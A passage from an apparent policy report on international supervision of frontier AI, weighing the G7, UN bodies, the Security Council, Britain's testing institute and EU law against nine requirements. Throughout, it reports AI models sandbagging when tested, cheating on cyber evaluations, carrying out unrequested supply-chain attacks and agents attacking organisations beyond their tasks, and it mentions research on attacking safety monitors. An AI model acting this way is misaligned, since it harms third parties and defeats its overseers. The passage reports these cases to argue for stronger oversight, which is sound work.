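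Countries outside the G7, such as Norway, Finland and Singapore, can also move quickly in small groups. On 28 October 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting on frontier AI safety with 22 countries and the European Commission. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that willing countries start by agreeing on categories of incident and a secure way to exchange information. His plan is voluntary too, but it addresses the lack of notice about incidents, on which the G7 and OECD have done almost nothing.

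Clubs like the G7 cannot easily include China. The G7 can agree quickly partly because its members have similar political systems and are mostly allies. Admitting China would give it authority over more frontier developers but would probably make agreement much slower.

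## The United Nations: near-universal membership and advisory powers

The United Nations has 193 member states, including China and the United States, so it has the reach that the G7 lacks. Its powers depend on which part of it is acting. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, can create bodies and make recommendations, but it cannot order a government to regulate an AI company. The UN's specialised agencies write standards and recommendations in their own fields. The Security Council can make decisions that bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

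### The Panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a recurring meeting about AI governance. They took another 11 months to settle what the two would do. The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly (2025) gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, they write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and can give updates up to twice a year. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,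 where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation. Neither body's mandate gives it a right to demand anything from a developer.

The Panel can only synthesise existing evidence, which seriously limits it. It does not test models, so it has nothing to work with if nobody has published evidence about a model.

The resolution also confines both bodies to the "non-military domain". That limit is workable for weapons, which states discuss elsewhere, but hard to apply to frontier models. A model that can break into a hospital's network can probably break into an army's as well, and it is unclear when the Panel would have to stop examining it.

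In July 2025, the UN General Assembly (2025) considered a draft that provided for voluntary contributions, which the UN would make public, and for a review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, gives a similar date in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says states could use the review to "give it more teeth" and have no earlier one planned.

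On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She added that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). Two Americans nevertheless sit on the Panel, as do two Chinese experts.

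The Panel has no authority over AI, so governments cede none by supporting it. The US government objects strongly to the Panel even though its 40 members only summarise research, and would presumably object much more to UN inspectors.

### What the Panel found about safeguards and access

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members wrote it in about a month and a half. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

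The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But each developer sets its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company verifies them. The companies also design most of the safety tests. Some laws require disclosures, yet government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors routinely examine.

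Even if every company acted with goodwill, that might not be enough, because some models seem to recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model could do worse on a test of dangerous skills than it would in ordinary use, either on its own or because a person had told it to. The Panel describes a possible remedy in which a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) is trained to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. An outside supervisor could use this method on a closed model only if the developer granted much deeper access than customers get, because the method requires more than typing in questions and reading the answers.

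The Panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". This finding supports the third premise better than the UN advisers' count of who had endorsed which text in 2024, because it concerns who can examine a model. But it describes testing in general, and a single institute with good access would be an exception.

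### Whose evidence the Panel uses

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critical response within a week. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the Panel warned about developers assessing themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them to describe how fast AI was improving. They also wanted to see the members' disagreements, since 40 experts from different fields must have had some, but found a "smoothed broad consensus". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel, described the same process more favourably at the launch. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the members had kept only what they could all accept.

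Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's limited financial disclosure. The Panel named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They are unlikely to oppose having a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

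The Panel could easily fix its disclosure problem, and it should. The European Medicines Agency, for example, keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The Panel's reliance on developers' evidence will be much harder to fix. If the companies hold most of the evidence, a panel that is only allowed to synthesise existing research has to use theirs or say very little. It could explain better how it allows for bias, as its critics ask, but it would need access to a company's models to check the company's claims.

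In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six or seven years each. Oweke attributes much of that time to the reviews that make the IPCC's work credible. IPCC member governments also approve the summaries line by line. The AI Panel has avoided all this because governments gave it a vague resolution with no rules of procedure, which leaves the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write their own. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Their presence makes the missing declarations harder to excuse, although four is a modest share and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about frontier models.

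Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat, because they hoped to draw on expertise from across the UN. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat sits in that office anyway. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* describes the office as having only "a handful of posts" and depending heavily on voluntary funding. Those resources are adequate for editing an annual report but would not be enough to test a model.

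### Geneva, July 2026

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and other co-chair, replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", referring to the first Global Dialogue, where the Panel would hand its report to governments.

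More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before. In 2024, the UN's advisers had found 118 states in none of the seven initiatives they counted, so the Dialogue seems to have closed much of the gap in representation.

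The Dialogue did much less about supervision. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what Guterres announced there: a pledge on child safety, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These may all be worthwhile, but none of them would require anyone to examine a model before its release. The Dialogue fulfilled the mandate governments had given it, which was to hold a discussion, but the attendance of so many states does not make it a supervisor.

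### The specialised agencies

UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), both UN agencies, were working on AI before the Panel existed. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the Panel redundant because it duplicates their work. That is a fair complaint about fragmentation, but the duplication matters less for supervision, because neither agency inspects frontier models either.

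The ITU, founded in 1865, sets technical standards for communications, most of which are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. It also administers some binding treaties, including the Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies. States accept the radio rules because their transmitters would otherwise interfere with each other, but a country that ignores an AI standard faces no such immediate penalty. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements. The agency is well connected to the industry, and its AI for Good Global Commission includes figures from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. However, someone would still need to check whether companies meet the standards.

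UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Hickok and colleagues call it the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics, but it does not bind states. UNESCO also offers a "readiness assessment" that helps governments find gaps in their own institutions. The assessment somewhat resembles ICAO's audits of aviation authorities, but it is voluntary and examines a country's general preparedness for AI rather than a regulator's ability to do a specific job. UNESCO's reach is also about to shrink, because the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

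### A council that can give orders

Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

When those five agree, the Council can do far more than advise. In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, it passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The resolution also created a Special Commission to inspect the country and supervise the destruction of these weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. The commission could visit sites that Iraq had declared and name others that it had not. An inspector who suspected an undeclared AI training run would need the same power to inspect undeclared sites.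 The Council also kept a trade embargo on Iraq, which gave the government a reason to cooperate. International inspectors were at work within two months of the resolution.

An AI supervisor with those powers would meet most of the nine requirements. It would still need testers, computers and a standard, but it could borrow or develop them, as the Special Commission borrowed experts from governments.

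Iraq, however, had just lost a war and had no veto. The United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, both have one. Each could veto a resolution to inspect laboratories on its own territory, such as OpenAI's or one in Shanghai. The Council could more easily send inspectors to a country with a rented data centre and no powerful allies, so its orders would be uneven in the same way as the Financial Action Task Force's lists.

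Iraq repeatedly obstructed the UN inspection commission despite its binding powers, and the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. American newspapers then reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. Companies and governments would similarly worry about who else might learn from an AI inspector's visit to a laboratory.

The Council could also impose a common duty on states without sending inspectors. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged every state to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to make their AI developers report incidents. Each government would then have to supervise its own companies. The permanent members might accept this more easily than foreign inspectors, but the resolution would still need their support.

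### The Council's meeting in September

The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. On 23 September 2026, France used its Council presidency to call a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting focused on these risks. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain. Treating AI this way would also avoid the limit on the Panel and the Dialogue, because the Council's mandate includes military threats.

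Four outside speakers made requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports in some detail:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about threats.
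- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests for models, notification of serious incidents, and systems that would let states verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents and suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do.

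All four asked for better information about incidents. Amodei's request came closest to supervision, because states cannot verify a company's commitment without evidence from outside that company. By Xinhua's account, though, nobody asked the Council to use its binding powers or to create an inspectorate like the one for Iraq. The speakers may have thought asking would be pointless.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also urged governments to develop their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security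 risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more welcoming and called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. This was an easy position to take while the United States was certain to object, and it does not show that China would admit inspectors to its own companies. France wanted an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Although Britain is a permanent member of the Security Council, he planned to pursue the matter through the G20, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency in 2027.

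In February, the American representative told the General Assembly that the UN should stick to its "core missions", listing international peace and security first. Seven months later, the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, took up AI as a security problem, and the United States objected to that too. The United States seems to oppose international control of AI in general, whichever part of the UN might exercise it.

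### Forty-three weeks between meetings

The second Dialogue is due in May 2027, about 43 weeks after the first in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model stays at the top of the group's capability index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change roughly six times between the two meetings.

A change of leader need not mean much, since the new model may be only slightly better than the old one. The Panel's own report offers a more useful measure. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Forty-three weeks is about 9.9 months, so the growth between Dialogues would be

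growth = 2^(9.9 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the length of tasks AI agents can manage doubles every seven months, they would manage tasks about 2.7 times as long by the second Dialogue as they did at the first. If it doubles every four months, the tasks would be about 5.5 times as long. If agents could do tasks that take a programmer a day in July, by May they could do tasks that take roughly three to five days, provided the trend holds, which is not guaranteed.

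A yearly meeting may be frequent enough for general principles, such as keeping people in control of AI, which still apply when a company releases a new model. Ministers also could not usefully meet every seven weeks. But the delay matters for anyone who has to judge a particular model. Most of the evidence in the Panel's July report dated from May or earlier, and by October several of the models it described were no longer the best available.

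The Panel can work faster than its annual reporting cycle. In September, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, it published a short thematic brief on AI agents that described the July attack on Hugging Face in detail. That turnaround of about two months was quick for the UN, but outside investigators had published their own findings weeks earlier. Oweke also says these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

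The Security Council has moved much faster than either body. In August 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. The UN can therefore act within hours when its most powerful members agree. Its slowness on AI comes partly from procedure, but mostly from disagreement among those members.

### Barbados, and a vote in New York

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In his opening speech, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

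This call is the closest the UN has come to requesting supervision of AI. Guterres wanted independent testers to examine advanced models and governments to report serious incidents across borders. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he hoped for comparable assessments and common terms, so that different national approaches could work together. He did not want identical rules everywhere. Accounts of the summit do not make clear who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a company that failed it.

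By the end of the day, the request had weakened. The closing call from Bridgetown asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' final declaration as a political appeal without firm funding pledges, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity that would start with about $3 billion, but the declaration named no donors.

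The one-year deadline looks optimistic even if members are willing. UN members spent 11 months agreeing on terms of reference for a panel that can only summarise research and a meeting limited to discussion. It took them another ten months to appoint the Panel and get a preliminary report. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to push them. He also said in Bridgetown that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a few companies. Supporters of a new body could quote him, but he was asking for deep reform of AI governance and had just given UN members the task.

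Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants any country that buys an AI system to be able to switch it off, as a condition of the purchase. She also thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. An off switch would give a small state some power over products it has bought, but none over an agent that a foreign company is testing internally, like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

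Two days after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes all member states, approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia proposed the draft, which warns against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI and again leaves out military uses, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The full membership would have another chance to vote at the Assembly's plenary, planned for 15 December.

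Support fell sharply from February, when 117 states voted for the Panel and only two voted against. In 2024, the Assembly had adopted an American and a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote. Many European governments were probably voting against Russia as much as against the text, so the result does not prove they have turned against the UN's work on AI. But even a resolution that mainly encourages discussion can now split the membership, and agreement on independent oversight would be much harder to reach.

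### The nine requirements applied

The UN needs two columns in the table because the UN bodies already working on AI have few powers, and the one with strong powers has so far only held meetings about it.

| Requirement | Panel, Dialogue and agencies | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To assess, discuss and recommend; the Panel and Dialogue only on civilian AI | Peace and security, which could include AI development if its members agreed |
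| Reach | Nearly every state, though the United States rejects a UN role in governing AI | Every state, except where a permanent member uses its veto |
| Notice | None of training runs; incident reports only proposed | None, but it could require it |
| Access | Published research and what developers share | None, but it could require it |
| Facilities | Forty experts and a small secretariat | None for AI |
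| Standard | Technical standards and ethical principles, with no agreed limit on dangerous capabilities | None |
| Verification | None | None, though it had inspectors in Iraq |
| Power to act | None over states or companies | Binding orders and sanctions, subject to the veto |
| Speed | A yearly report and meeting, with short briefs in between | Hours if the permanent members agree |

The bodies in the left-hand column fit the third premise because they have a mandate to study and discuss frontier AI but not to supervise it, and they lack the facilities to examine a model. The Security Council fits less well with the claim that no existing forum has the authority, because on paper it has more authority than any new agency is likely to receive. It lacks facilities and the agreement of its permanent members, but a new agency would also need the agreement of two of those members, the United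 States and China, to inspect their companies.

The UN's wide membership is more useful for some of the nine requirements than for others. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on cross-border issues, and gave monitoring AI incidents as an example. A warning system benefits from including every country, since an agent that escapes from a test can turn up on a server in any of them. Only a few countries need to take part in testing a frontier model, as long as they include the one where the developer keeps it.

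## Testing institutes, summits and European law: where facilities and legal power are found

Britain has tested frontier models since 2023, although most of the companies that make them are American. Its AI Security Institute can do much of the technical work that the G7 and the UN cannot. The European Union has less testing experience, but its law binds any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. These are the best counterexamples to the third premise, that no existing forum has both a mandate and facilities. The British institute is strictly a national body rather than a forum, but it coordinates an international network of similar institutes, and other governments can use its findings.

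### A government that can test models

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It evaluated over 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' funding at the old rate.

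The old rate was already less than half of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification, though the IAEA has far more places to inspect. Most of the developers are in the United States, but the American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

A 2026 evaluation shows some of what the British money buys. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, without the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking requests. In a simulation, it tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) when nobody had asked for one. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs,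 compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

As with the imaginary Canadian model, no rule determined whether that was too high. OpenAI alone decided to release Astra, and had begun doing so before the institute published the result on 28 September. OpenAI may have learned of the finding earlier and improved its safeguards, and customers get a version with the filters on.

The institute doesn't claim that its tests could settle such a decision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes its view that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" of safety. Small changes to the wording of a test can alter the result, and nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It had found that giving agents more computing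 power changed how capable they appeared, so a supervisor with a small budget could underestimate a model.

Besides finished products, it tests the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own models. In July its staff published early lessons from attacking these monitors. Better monitors at OpenAI might have led someone to notice the Medicare breach in fewer than 54 days.

The institute has also had its own accident during a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, publishing a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and describing its new security measures and the work still to do. Still, a public supervisor with good staff made the kind of mistake it was meant to catch in companies, and it is hard to see why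 a new international agency would avoid such mistakes in its first years.

### Access by permission

The institute can test closed models only if companies let it. It has no legal power to make them share anything, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The UK institute depends on permission to test new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not provide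 Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. That is the time between press reports of the hold and press reports of its end, so the interruption may have been longer. It may also have been narrower than it sounded, because ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. By mid-October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

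A leading AI model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so seventeen days is about a third of the useful time for inspecting it.

Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. In July the institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. Britain can therefore test some Chinese models without an agreement with China. But the testers have to wait until the weights are public, when it is too late to recall them. Open models are also somewhat behind the frontier. In the institute's cyber tests, two other recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

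### A network of institutes

On 21 November 2024, ten governments and public bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It describes the members as "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. China and India are not members.

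In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes", but the network was technical from the start and its membership stayed the same, as the list in UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) shows. The change is therefore weak evidence of a retreat, even with an American government that dislikes talk of AI safety.

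The members have tested models together. In one exercise, Singapore, Japan and the UK led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States. A later exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

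These were mainly tests of the evaluation methods themselves. If institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa examine the same model and get different results, a company can choose the result it prefers, so common methods are a necessary step towards a common standard. In early 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the network published *Best Practice* (2026), which starts with how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable tests.

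The network has no power over developers, so it cannot require a company to submit a model, and joining does not give members access to models they lacked. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving such a network authority to pause development, while Chesterman and Hall would make it a foundation for the agency they propose. Both ideas would need states to grant powers that the members do not have even in their own countries. The British institute, for example, could not pause a training run in London.

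### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institutes came out of a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments help test their models before release, which mattered more for supervision. Britain announced its institute at the same time and commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio has led.

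At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This went further than the G7's code, which has no such stopping point. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody was assigned to check them. Ten countries and the EU also signed the statement of intent that led to the international network of testing institutes.

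After Seoul, the summits did much less for supervision. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. The United States and the UK declined to sign the final statement. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States joined more than 80 other signatories, including China, in signing a voluntary declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits. The network presented its agreed testing practices before that summit, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but governments gave it no new powers.

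The two smallest summits in the series therefore did the most for supervision. It was fair to include more countries, many of which had urgent concerns other than frontier models, but a text that 80 governments can sign is unlikely to give any of them the right to enter an AI laboratory.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but Britain has put more effort into its G20 presidency that year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage risk. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries.

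The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He relied on a letter in which the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

### What European law allows

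The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU, such as OpenAI.

The Commission's powers, in Articles 91 to 93 and 101, form a sequence:

1. It can ask a provider for documents and other information.
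2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
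4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access.

The largest possible fine follows a simple formula:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million. That is large enough for its directors to notice, but perhaps less than the developer would lose by delaying a model.

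The European Commission can legally require AI developers to cooperate, which the British institute can only ask them to do. The Commission is the clearest example so far of a body outside the United States with legal power over American developers. However, ordering a recall would do little about models whose weights are public.

### Which duties apply before release

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the text of the AI Act supports a more limited reading.

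The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate other models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can receive notice before training ends. The Canadian company's run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be twenty times the threshold.

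Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Act's preamble says providers should test a model particularly before it first goes on the market. Most of the leading American developers have signed a code of practice in which they agree to send the AI Office a report on a model by the time they release it.

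Some duties apply before release, mainly to the company, which has to test the model and keep the evidence. The Commission can check afterwards whether the company did so properly.

Article 2 creates a large gap by excluding research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally may never come under the rules. OpenAI attributed the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a model of this kind.

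Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. Two provisions support the Commission's case. The Act requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale, and the exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents did end up in real-world conditions, but nobody planned that, and the phrase refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The exclusion therefore probably applies to a model that OpenAI never offered to customers. If several released models took part in the same incident, the Commission has a better case for investigating those.

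### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because the Commission had publicly confirmed the requests before the 29th.

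The AI Office sent one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The OECD, by contrast, publishes the Hiroshima reports as they arrive.

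Requests are only the first step, and by early December there were no reports that the Commission had forced an evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't. It has fined American technology companies under other laws, including Google, which it ordered to pay €890 million in July under its competition rules for digital markets.

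The Commission's facilities are weaker than its legal powers. In 2025 it put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office has many duties besides frontier models. The number who could examine a frontier model in technical depth was certainly smaller, and probably well below the British institute's 100 or more. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, reported in September that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until those are ready, the Commission may struggle to use its right to inspect models. It can hire outside experts, though the companies compete for the same people.

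### The Council of Europe's convention

Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty.

Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the EU, the UK and the United States. Brookings wrongly describes it as signed by all 46 Council of Europe members and 36 other states. A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, to come into force, and it did not have them by its first anniversary.

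States that ratify the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, and provide ways to complain. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can apply the treaty's rules directly or choose its own measures to address the risks, so it has considerable freedom in how it treats a frontier developer.

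The convention exempts much of what a supervisor would want to examine. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that opened non-public health files might meet that condition, but a state would first have to find out about it.

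Under the convention, governments mostly monitor one another. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have some domestic oversight body. The convention has no inspectors. Although it is binding, it would do less to supervise a frontier developer than the British institute's voluntary agreements already do. Its main value is for people harmed by the use of AI.

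### Expertise and power in different places

The table shows the results for the nine requirements. It omits the summits because they meet none of the requirements themselves apart from reach, although they led to the institutes and the companies' promises.

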